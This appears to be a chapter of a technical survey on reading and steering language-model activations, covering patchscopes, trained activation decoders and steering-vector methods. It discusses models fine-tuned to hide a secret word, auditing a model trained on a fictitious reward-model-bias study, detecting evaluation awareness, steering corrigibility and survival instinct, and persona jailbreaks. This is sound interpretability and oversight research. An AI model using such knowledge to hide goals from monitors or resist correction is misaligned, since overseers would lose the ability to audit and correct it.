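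Two other groups developed similar methods at about the same time. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how far ahead the text can be predicted from a single activation. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New" and then "York". They took the activation at "in" and inserted it at the same layer into the last position of a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", then checked whether the model's continuation of that prompt also produced "York".

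They also replaced the generic prompt with ten vectors for each layer, trained to make the target run's predictions match the source run's while GPT-J itself stayed fixed. On 1,000 test positions, this version predicted the token after the next one with over 48% accuracy at its best layer, layer 14 of 28. Accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. The target run also receives the next token, so some of the 48% can come from that token alone, as when "York" follows "New". A simple model that predicts each token from only the previous one was right 20.1% of the time.

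On the same activations at layer 14, the generic prompts were right only about 20% of the time. So when a patchscope with a hand-written prompt fails to find something, the prompt may be the reason. Training the prompt avoids this problem but gives up one of the main attractions of Patchscopes, needing no training. It also optimizes the prompt to match the model's output, as the tuned lens's training does for the lens. Future Lens is also limited to showing the words the model is about to write, whereas a patchscope's prompt can be about anything.

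In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) gave Llama-2-70B-Chat an instruction instead of a pattern to continue. Their target prompt contains five placeholder tokens where a user's message would be, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replace all five placeholders with the same activation at layer 3, whatever layer it came from. Inserting it this early leaves almost nothing of the original placeholder for the model to describe. In their tests, inserting before layer 20 generally gave higher accuracy than inserting later.

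A model that has started a description tends to continue it from general knowledge. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" is likely with or without the activation, so its score is low.

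They tested the method on short texts from a text-adventure generator, which require the model to track the states of objects. They took the activation at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states. It was right 60–80% of the time, more often with later source layers, and performed about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the lower end of that range is not impressive. The 7B and 13B versions scored lower, mainly because they often ignored the two options. Among answers that chose one of the options, the three sizes were about equally accurate.

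Chen and colleagues also used SelfIE's descriptions to change the model, which is some evidence that the descriptions track something the model uses. They first told the model to value humans above aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then used the descriptions to choose a pair of activations and trained layer 6 to turn the first into the second, whose description was about equality. After this training, the model favored humans in 2% of scenarios, compared with 95% when they chose the activations at random.

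### Patchscopes on newer models

Researchers have since adapted the method to models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) used a two-option prompt like SelfIE's to test whether the activation for an ambiguous name identifies the right entity. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step, then moved activations from the written reasoning into a run on another prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a version in which the second prompt asks only for the answer, and the moved activation replaces the one at that prompt's final position. If the model then answers correctly, the activation held enough information to produce the answer, even when the written reasoning ended in a wrong one. A changed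 answer is much weaker evidence, because almost any replacement at the final position strongly affects the output.

Results can also depend on how the experimenter runs the code. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) ran patchscopes on Llama 3 for six tasks, first in parallel on several graphics cards and then one after another. The average score was 0.38 in parallel and 0.49 in sequence. The paper attributes the gap to non-determinism. But the sequential run did better on all six tasks, which looks more like a systematic difference between the two set-ups than random variation.

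Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested whether a model answers a multi-step question by working through the steps in order, layer by layer. If it does, each intermediate entity should become decodable at an earlier layer than the answer that depends on it. They used questions with two, three and four steps, and kept only those where the model answered the whole question and every separate step correctly. This left 408 questions for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3 8B. They ran each patch three times and combined the results.

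For every layer, they took the activation at the last token of the subject, where the chain starts, and at the last token of the question. They inserted it at a placeholder in a target prompt and recorded the first layer at which each entity appeared in the generated text. These are the average layers for the first intermediate entity at the subject and the final answer at the end of the question:

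| Model and number of steps | First intermediate entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2 steps | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, 3 steps | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, 4 steps | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2 steps | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, 3 steps | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, 4 steps | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appears in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity, which should be impossible if the model takes the steps in order. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They conclude that models recall several related facts at once, including the eventual answer, in early layers and select among them later. They report that the inversion becomes more common as the number of steps grows, and that it would not have shown up in studies limited to two-step questions.

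The averages support this less strongly than the name suggests. Only one of the six rows shows a reversal. In three-step questions, the final answer did appear before the second intermediate entity, which averaged 5.24 at the subject in GPT-J and 7.41 in Llama 3. But in GPT-J's four-step questions, of which there were only 42, all three intermediate entities appeared at the subject before the final answer appeared at the end.

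Early-layer readings can also be false positives. Text generated from early activations is noisy, and common names, such as those of large countries, appear in it by chance more often than obscure ones. If final answers tend to be more common names than intermediate entities, the final answers will seem to appear earlier. Liu and colleagues filter the generated text by similarity to reduce this problem, and the reversal in Llama 3 remains with every filter they tried.

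They also tested whether the early activations matter. They replaced one activation at a time in a normal run with its counterpart from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They infer that early recall of the answer influences the model's choice, more so in the weaker model and on longer chains. But the replacement changes everything the activation holds about the subject, so the test can show that the model uses the activation but not that it uses the particular answer the patchscope found there.

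## Whether a patchscope's answer comes from the activation or from the model that decodes it

When a patchscope names the right city, the name may have come from the weights of the model that decodes the activation rather than from the activation. The activation receives nothing more from the source prompt after the move, and the target prompt doesn't contain the answer, but these two facts don't show that the activation held the city's name.

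Suppose an activation encodes only "France". We insert it at x in "The capital of x is", a prompt much like one that Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest. The remaining layers can look up the capital as they would if the prompt contained the word "France", and the model writes "Paris". It would also write "Paris" if the source run had already retrieved the capital, so we can't tell from the output whether the capital was retrieved in the source run or during decoding.

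If we keep the target prompt and the decoding model fixed and always pick the most probable token, the output depends only on the inserted activation. So if activations from prompts about France and Japan lead to "Paris" and "Tokyo", we can still conclude that the activations differ in a way that identifies the country. But they need not encode the capital, because the decoding model can supply it from its own weights once it has the country. This fits the weaker claim by Ghandeharioun and colleagues that the later layers help to decode the information.

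If the source and target models are the same, "Paris" is at least something the model can work out from that activation. It doesn't show that the source run had already worked it out at that layer, which is what matters when studying the order of a model's steps. For example, Liu and colleagues found final answers surprisingly early in Llama 3, but the target run could have partly produced them. If the two models differ, the decoder can even output a fact that the source model never learned.

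### What counted as a correct answer

When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested extracting facts about a subject, they kept only examples where GPT-J, given an ordinary text prompt, produced the right answer within 20 tokens. The filter is reasonable because no method can extract a fact the model lacks. But it also means the target run could supply every answer itself once it had identified the subject.

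An answer counted as correct if any target layer produced it, so the patchscope had 28 attempts per source activation in GPT-J, while the probe had one. If each attempt had a 3% chance of being correct by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one would be correct 1 − 0.97^28 = 57% of the time. Neighboring layers produce similar texts, so luck probably raises the patchscope's accuracy by less than this, but the effect could be considerable for questions with few plausible answers, such as the color of a fruit.

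A success under this rule means that the model can reach the answer from at least one target layer. That is a valid finding, but the success rate isn't comparable with the probe's accuracy. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 28 texts to believe. Measuring how much of the score is luck would require repeating the procedure without the activation, with the same number of attempts.

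*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers made up profiles of people, shuffled the attributes among them and fine-tuned the source model on the result. The patchscope then found a person's favorite sport 24% of the time and favorite board game 27% of the time. The researchers also prompted a model without any activation, 32 times per question to match Llama's 32 layers, using a different random seed each time. At least one of the 32 attempts was right 19% of the time for both sports and board games. So repeated guessing would produce most of the patchscope's apparent success. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the prompted model's wordier replies, which may not reach an answer within 20 tokens, but it doesn't test this plausible explanation.

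### Interference from the target prompt

The target prompt is another source of error. In placeholder contamination, the description picks up traces of the original "x" from the layers below the patch. This complicates any comparison between layers in which the source and target layers change together, because a worse description may be due to more leftover placeholder rather than less information in the activation.

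Always inserting at an early layer avoids most of this, but then the early layers have to process a kind of vector they never normally receive. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced a token's embedding with an activation from a middle-to-late layer, and a copy of the model that had not been trained to decode activations wrote nonsense. The scale of the inserted vector also matters. Even for trained decoders, they made it much larger than a normal embedding, and they suspect that the early layers distort large vectors less.

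Whether a patchscope recovers any information from an activation can depend on the wording of the target prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct over a scientific document and inserted the result into a target prompt. When the prompt was a question about the document's topic, the output described the document as empty. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the continuation contained some information about the topic, though 100 of 500 outputs degenerated into repetition. A researcher who had tried only the question might have concluded that the activation held no information about the topic.

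### Tests of where the answer comes from

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* calls information privileged if we can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. It tests patchscopes and LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt that trains the decoder. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the source model first reads a prompt that gives it a trait, such as a persona or a goal. A commercial language model writes these prompts, along with questions and answers about the trait. Training then adjusts the decoder's weights so that the decoder writes the matching answer when given the source model's activations and a question. This gets the decoder used to taking activations as input, which the decoder in an untrained patchscope has not learned to do.

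In the first test, the researchers gave the decoding model the source text and the question, but no activation. These are the average accuracies over six types of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscope | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activation | 64% | 68% |

The paper argues that a method with access to privileged information should beat the text-only baseline. But here the source model and the decoder start from the same weights, so they encode the same facts, and even a decoder that read activations perfectly would add little. The result shows that these benchmarks can't distinguish a faithful decoder from an unfaithful one, but it isn't evidence that the decoders are unfaithful. Training alone doesn't explain the gap between the two decoders, since LatentQA receives activations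 from every position in the text and the patchscope receives them from only one.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether a decoder could be answering from a reconstruction of the source text. They trained separate models to recover the text from layer-15 activations. Given the activations at all positions, these models recovered it almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Given one activation, they scored 13 at best. A typical reconstruction of "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" kept the phrase but changed the date to September 23, 2003. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text averaged 64% when the text came from all positions, the same as the LatentQA decoder. When the text came from a single activation, it averaged about 30%, compared with the patchscope's 38% over 32 attempts. So reconstructing the text is a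 feasible way to get the answers, though the test doesn't show that either decoder does this.

The third test gives the source model facts that the decoder lacks. The researchers wrote biographies and interviews for 72 fictitious people and fine-tuned the source model on them, leaving the decoder as it was. In one version the attributes fit the names, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In another, the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In a third, the names and attributes are all invented, like Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. These are Llama's results for country of origin:

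| Version | Patchscope | LatentQA decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 17% | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA decoder was inferring nationality from the name rather than reading it from the activations. It scored 72% on the fine-tuned model but only 3% on the shuffled version, where 94% of its answers matched the original, unshuffled countries.

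The zeros for the invented people are harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model had learned the facts, since it completed sentences like "x is from" correctly 86% of the time. But the activations came from the sentence "My name is x", which the model can process without recalling a country, so they may not have held one for the decoder to read. On a larger version of the invented dataset, with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe reached only 18–38%.

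The researchers also reversed the set-up, training the decoder but not the source model on the invented facts. A faithful decoder should then find nothing. The patchscope gave the "correct" attributes 24–50% of the time and the LatentQA decoder 12–45%. On average, both did slightly better than in a companion test where the source model had learned the facts too. The comparison is rough because the companion test used people the decoder hadn't seen in training, and with so few possible values, some answers are lucky guesses. Still, I would expect a decoder that reads the source model to do much better when the source model has learned the facts.

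All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether larger decoders are more faithful.

### Whether training the decoder helps

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LatentQA-style decoders, which they call activation oracles, on a wider mix of tasks. They added classification questions and a task in which the decoder predicts the text around the activations it receives. Each addition improved results in settings far from the training data. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, in which it has to lead the user to the secret word "tree" without saying it. The activation oracle revealed both the goal and the word.

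The source model never writes "tree", so the oracle can't copy the word from a reconstructed text. But if the activations come from a conversation that already contains hints, the oracle could reconstruct those hints and guess the word from them. To control for this, one could show the same conversation to a model that has no access to the activations and ask it to guess the word.

Predicting the surrounding text also directly trains the behavior that the reconstruction test raised concerns about. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this confound makes oracles hard to evaluate, and criticizes both the text-prediction task and the LatentQA dataset. It proposes better conversational data, text written by the source model itself, activations from several layers and positions, and a larger inserted vector. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised task,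 which nobody has found yet.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that after two or three million training examples of reproducing preceding text, some of their oracles attempted to reproduce the text on one evaluation instead of answering the question. Rewording a question also shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. The privileged-information study found that a LatentQA decoder could take its answer from the question. When the decoder was given activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and told that the official currency "must be the Shekel", its answer agreed. A milder suggestion, that the currency might be the forint, didn't mislead it.

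Natural language autoencoders remove the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the source model together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the average squared error

E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. No one has to supply a correct description. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The process starts from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the source text, which bring the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

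This objective penalizes a description that leaves out what the activation holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Quoting the source text would work very well, because the reconstructor is a copy of the source model's early layers and could recompute the activation from the quotation. The verbalizer sometimes quotes sentences verbatim, but it can't quote everything, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and many source texts are longer. The starting summaries may also add bias, because the prompt for them asks Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about".

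The descriptions also contain many false claims about the source text, and the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training. These claims usually get the theme right but a detail wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text only mentions his dynasty. Deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Claims that recur at several neighboring positions are more likely to be true. We can check these claims only because the source text is available, and no such check exists for claims about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode.

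One of their most impressive results is especially open to the decoder-knowledge objection. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Natural language autoencoders trained on ordinary text sometimes named the Oxford study when describing this model's activations. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already contained information about the study. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes it much harder to show that a particular activation represented the study.

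Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. Autoencoders that started from the same weights but were trained on a later layer of the same model didn't produce terms related to reward models. If the verbalizer's weights were the only source, the layer should matter less.

A test on Claude Opus 4.6 is more convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's activations with a vector representing "this is a test" while it answered evaluation questions. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the vector was added and less often when it was subtracted, even on multiple-choice benchmarks where the model's written answers never mentioned testing. The prompts were the same, so reconstructing the prompt can't explain the change.

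Training the decoder fixes the problem of unfamiliar input, and it fixes the leftover placeholder by inserting the activation at the very start. The decoder still has its own knowledge, though, and its guesses are harder to detect once it has learned to write fluent, plausible answers. The training is also not always easy to repeat. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* couldn't reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint, but the privileged-information study got results consistent with the original after small changes to the code.

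### Controls for a single reading

Suppose an activation from a text about France yields "Paris" when inserted at x in the prompt "The capital of x is". A simple control is to insert an activation from a text about Japan in the same place, and then an average activation. If "Paris" still appears, it came from the prompt or the decoder. If the Japanese activation yields "Tokyo", the inserted activation at least identifies the country.

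To tell whether the activation carries the capital or only the country, we need a source model and a decoder that give different capitals. We could fine-tune the source model to answer that France's capital is Lyon and leave the decoder unchanged. If the decoder now writes "Lyon", the capital must have come from the activation, provided that the source text doesn't mention Lyon. If it writes "Paris", the decoder filled in the capital itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests avoiding fine-tuning by finding inputs on which two existing models already give different answers, then checking whether the source model's activations change the decoder's answer.

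A careful user chooses the layers, wording and scale on separate examples with known answers, then scores one output per question across the whole set of readings. The text-only baseline should get the same number of attempts and enough tokens to finish its answer. Repeating the test with reworded questions, including some that suggest a wrong answer, shows how much the prompt contributes. When the decoder recovers nothing, a probe on the same activations can help determine whether the information was missing or the decoder failed to read it. Showing that the source model uses the information still requires an intervention in the source run.

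## Activation steering: how a steering vector is computed and added

A patchscope moves an activation into another prompt to find out what it holds. Activation steering changes an activation to change what the model writes. During a run, we add a fixed vector v, the steering vector, to the residual stream at some layer l:

h_l ← h_l + αv

The number α is the steering strength. The layers after l compute from the changed value, while the model's weights stay the same. A negative α pushes the output away from the property that v represents. The formula adds the same vector for every prompt, unlike concept swaps with the Jacobian lens, where the change depends on what the activation already contains. It doesn't specify which layer and token positions to change, how large to make α, how long v should be or, most importantly, where v comes from.

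### Steering the toy model

In the toy model, the steering vector v = (−1, 1) has dot products of −2, 2 and 0 with the output rows for Paris, Rome and "blue". Each unit of steering strength therefore lowers the logit for Paris by 2, raises the logit for Rome by 2 and leaves the logit for "blue" unchanged.

| Strength | Middle activation after steering | Final activation | Paris | Rome | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
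| 0 | (0.5, 1.0) | (2.0, 1.0) | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | (0, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | (−0.5, 2.0) | (1.0, 2.0) | 11.9% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | (−2.5, 4.0) | (−1.0, 4.0) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Without steering, Paris's logit is 2 higher than Rome's. A strength of 0.5 makes the two logits equal, and a strength of 1 reverses the original probabilities. In a real model, a small steering vector v also shifts the logits in proportion to its strength α. Ignoring the final normalization, the shift is about αW_U J v, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers for that prompt.

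Larger strengths only raise the toy model's probability of Rome, but they make real models repeat themselves or write nonsense. The toy can't become incoherent because its later layers add (1.5, 0) whatever their input. Real layers were trained only on ordinary activations, so they may handle a heavily steered one badly. Normalization adds to the problem because a very long steering vector makes it shrink the rest of the activation, as outlier dimensions do. A real model also writes a whole text, so each badly chosen word becomes part of the input for the next.

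### ActAdd: one pair of prompts

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to subtract one activation from another. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) call their version Activation Addition, or ActAdd, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They run the model on a contrast pair such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activations entering layer l, and subtract the second from the first, which cancels out whatever the two prompts have in common. What remains is assumed to be mainly the intended property, but with a single pair it also includes every other difference between the prompts, such as how common each word is.

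If the prompts have several tokens, ActAdd pads the shorter one to the same length and computes a separate difference at each position. It then adds these differences to the first few positions of the user's prompt. The steering affects the new text only through attention from later positions to the changed ones.

The best-known experiment used GPT-2-XL, the 48-layer model on which nostalgebraist had tried the logit lens. The steering vector came from contrasting "weddings" with a blank prompt. Adding it at layer 6, where it worked best, made over 90% of completions mention weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also worked at the first layer, but became less effective after layer 6. Counting wedding words doesn't show whether the text makes sense, but Turner and colleagues also found that the vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting existing sentences about weddings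 without making it much worse at predicting other sentences. Vectors for other topics had smaller effects. GPT-3.5 judged steered completions to be on topic 5–20% more often than unsteered ones for every topic except art.

The paper tested whether steering could reduce toxicity in OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, using 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit offensive text. Steering lowered the average toxicity score from .134 to .112. Disfluency, measured as another model's perplexity on the text, rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and the continuations became less relevant to their prompts. With the newer Llama 3 8B, steering lowered toxicity only from .114 to .108. Unsteered Llama 3 was thus almost as inoffensive as steered OPT, and much more fluent. The paper reports far worse fluency for several competing methods, but most of those figures come from studies that sampled text with looser settings,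 so they aren't directly comparable.

### Contrastive activation addition: an average over many pairs

Using more pairs removes much of the accidental difference. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of them:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a_l(p, c⁺) − a_l(p, c⁻) ]

The sum runs over a dataset D of questions p, each with an answer c⁺ that shows the behavior and an answer c⁻ that shows its opposite. The function a_l gives the activation at layer l, at the position of the answer. In one question, the model's developers want it to use more slang, and it can answer A to consent or B to decline. The two prompts for this question differ only in the answer letter at the end.

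The activation at that letter also encodes whether the letter is A or B, but this difference cancels out if A is the target answer in about half of the pairs. Differences that always accompany the behavior remain in the vector. For example, if the answer that accepts correction were usually "yes", the vector would partly encode agreement.

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 Chat. These are some of the average probabilities that the 13B model gave to the target answer on 50 new questions for each behavior:

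| Behavior | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy here, although the paper says the method consistently steers every behavior. Effects on free text also varied. When GPT-4 rated the 7B model's written answers, going from strength −1 to +1 raised the corrigibility score from 2.30 to 4.70, but the refusal score only from 4.60 to 4.62. Steering could add to the effect of instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigible behavior raised the 13B model's probability of a corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Accuracy on a general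 knowledge test was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

A vector computed at layer 13 of the 7B model also worked when added at other layers, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Representational drift could explain this drop, since vectors for the same behavior became less similar as the distance between layers grew. Panickssery and colleagues suggest instead that the model has already used the information by then, so it is too late to change it. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

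### Inference-time intervention: selected attention heads

Both methods so far change the whole residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, change only the outputs of certain attention heads. They took 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output x while the model wrote its answer:

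x ← x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's "truthful" direction and σ is the standard deviation of its output along that direction, so the strength α is measured in standard deviations. The chosen value, α = 15, is far beyond any head's normal variation, but each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Since every shift is constant and each head passes its output to the stream through a fixed matrix, the shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector. The method therefore applies the general formula at several layers at once, and a developer can build it permanently into the model's weights.

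The selection assumes that the heads from which truth is easiest to decode are also good ones to steer. This needed testing, because a model may not use information that can be decoded from its heads. The main score was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, which penalizes a model for always replying "I have no comment". In one comparison, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 35.4% with all heads shifted and 42.3% with only the selected heads shifted.

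That comparison took θ from the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers. Using the probe's own direction gave 34.8%, and a random direction gave 31.2%. So the direction that best separates true from false answers isn't necessarily the best one for steering. Suppose the averages for true and false answers differ by 10 in one number, which has a variance of 100, and by 1 in an independent second number, which has a variance of 0.1. An optimal linear classifier weights each number by its difference divided by its variance, which gives 0.1 and 10, so the probe's direction would lie almost entirely along the second number. The mean difference is (10, 1), which lies mostly along the first number, where most of the actual change is.

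On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the combined score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, a related model, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues recommend setting α by trial and error, according to how much helpfulness the user is willing to give up.

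### Principal components and contrast vectors

Computing a mean difference requires labels for which prompt in each pair shows the property. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) mostly avoid labels by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They apply PCA to the differences between paired activations and take the first component as v. They typically need only 5 to 128 examples.

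For processes such as honesty, *Representation Engineering* reverses the sign of every other difference before running PCA. PCA normally subtracts the average first, so if all the differences pointed the same way, it would remove the direction they shared. With alternating signs, the average is close to zero and the shared direction appears as variation. The method assumes that the property accounts for more of this variation than anything else that differs within the pairs. PCA also doesn't determine which end of the direction is honest, so choosing the sign still requires a few labels.

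Zou and colleagues consider it a drawback that such a vector pushes every input in the same direction. To compute their alternative, a contrast vector, they run the model on the same input under two opposite instructions and use the difference between the resulting activations as v for that input. They found this considerably more effective, but it requires extra runs for every new input.

### Optimizing a vector for one sentence

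All of these methods compute v from activations the model produces naturally. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, instead start from a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until the model writes a chosen sentence. For a sentence x_1, …, x_T, they look for

v = argmax_z Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), z)

where z is the vector added during the run. On the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, a single vector added at layer 6 or 7 reproduced sentences of up to 128 words almost perfectly. Adding it to the first position alone was nearly as good.

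Vectors added to the embeddings did much worse, with a BLEU score of 34 out of 100, and those added just before the output matrix scored 7. Subramani and colleagues attribute the second failure to how little computation remains at that point. A constant vector added there raises the same tokens' logits by the same amount at every position, so it can't produce a sequence of different words.

The method assumes only that some vector produces the desired output. Finding one doesn't show that the model normally represents the sentence along that direction. In 63 of 64 cases, all eight random starting points led to vectors that reproduced the sentence. The solution therefore isn't unique, although the eight vectors lay close together.

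Subtracting the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones gave a sentiment direction. Steering "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment changed nothing at strengths up to 1. A strength of 1.5 produced repetitions of "bitter taste", and 2 produced "the taste is unpleasant."

### Layer, positions and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. The best was layer 6 of 48 for the wedding vector, 13 of 32 for most behaviors in Llama 2 7B, and 6 or 7 of 12 for the optimized vectors. The layer has to be late enough for the model to represent the property in a usable form, and early enough for later layers to act on it.

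Methods differ in the token positions where they add the steering vector. ActAdd adds it only at the beginning of the prompt, while contrastive activation addition adds it at every position after the prompt. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B throughout the prompt and for a set number of generated tokens. As they increased the steering strength, answers that were both harmful and coherent became more common, then less common as the output degenerated.

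A strength can only be interpreted together with the length of v, since strength 3 with a vector of length 2 has the same effect as strength 1 with a vector of length 6 in the same direction. Panickssery and colleagues give the vectors for different behaviors the same length within a layer, but let the length vary between layers because activations tend to grow as they pass through the network. They compared all layers at the same strength and acknowledge that this may have affected which layer performed best. Others measure strength relative to the average length of the activations at the layer, which makes strengths easier to compare across layers and models.

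### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Adding −αv doesn't remove a property from an activation. To remove the component along v, we have to project it out, as amnesic probing does:

h ← h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

In the toy model, the middle activation (0.5, 1.0) has a dot product of 0.5 with v = (−1, 1), and ‖v‖² is 2. Projecting out v therefore subtracts 0.25v, which leaves (0.75, 0.75) and raises the probability of Paris from 88% to 95%. Subtracting all of v instead gives (1.5, 0) and raises the probability to 99.7%. Repeating the projection would change nothing, but subtracting v again would move the activation further in the same direction.

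Adding the same vector everywhere also doesn't account for how much of the property is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes contrastive activation addition for this.

If two prompts' activations start with different components along v, they still differ after the same αv is added. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that the strength α alone therefore doesn't determine how the model behaves. One remedy, used in a study of the personas that chatbots adopt, is to set a minimum for the component along v and add only enough of v to reach it.

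### Steering and monitoring the Assistant persona

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate, obtained from descriptions of the traits. They used the vectors to steer models and to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent such changes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from single traits to whole characters, including the helpful Assistant that chatbots play by default. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

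Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. Every role had five system prompts, each combined with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They used another language model to filter out responses that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over all tokens of the remaining responses to get a vector for the role. To get the Assistant Axis, they averaged the activations for the model's ordinary responses in the same way and subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles.

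PCA on the role vectors gave a similar direction without using the ordinary responses. Its first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of every model. Roles like reviewer and consultant lay towards one end of the component, and roles like bard and ghost towards the other. So the axis reflects the main way the roles differ. But these responses differ in much more than one letter, so the axis may also include differences in style and vocabulary.

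They tested the axis's effect by adding it at every token position in a middle layer. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to lose their usual identity when given a role. When asked to act as a debugger and then asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real name, but with steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a malicious persona, which succeeded 65–89% of the time without steering. The steered model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

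Researchers can also use the same axis to monitor a model, by taking the axis's dot product with the average activation of each response. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The monitored models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about AI consciousness.

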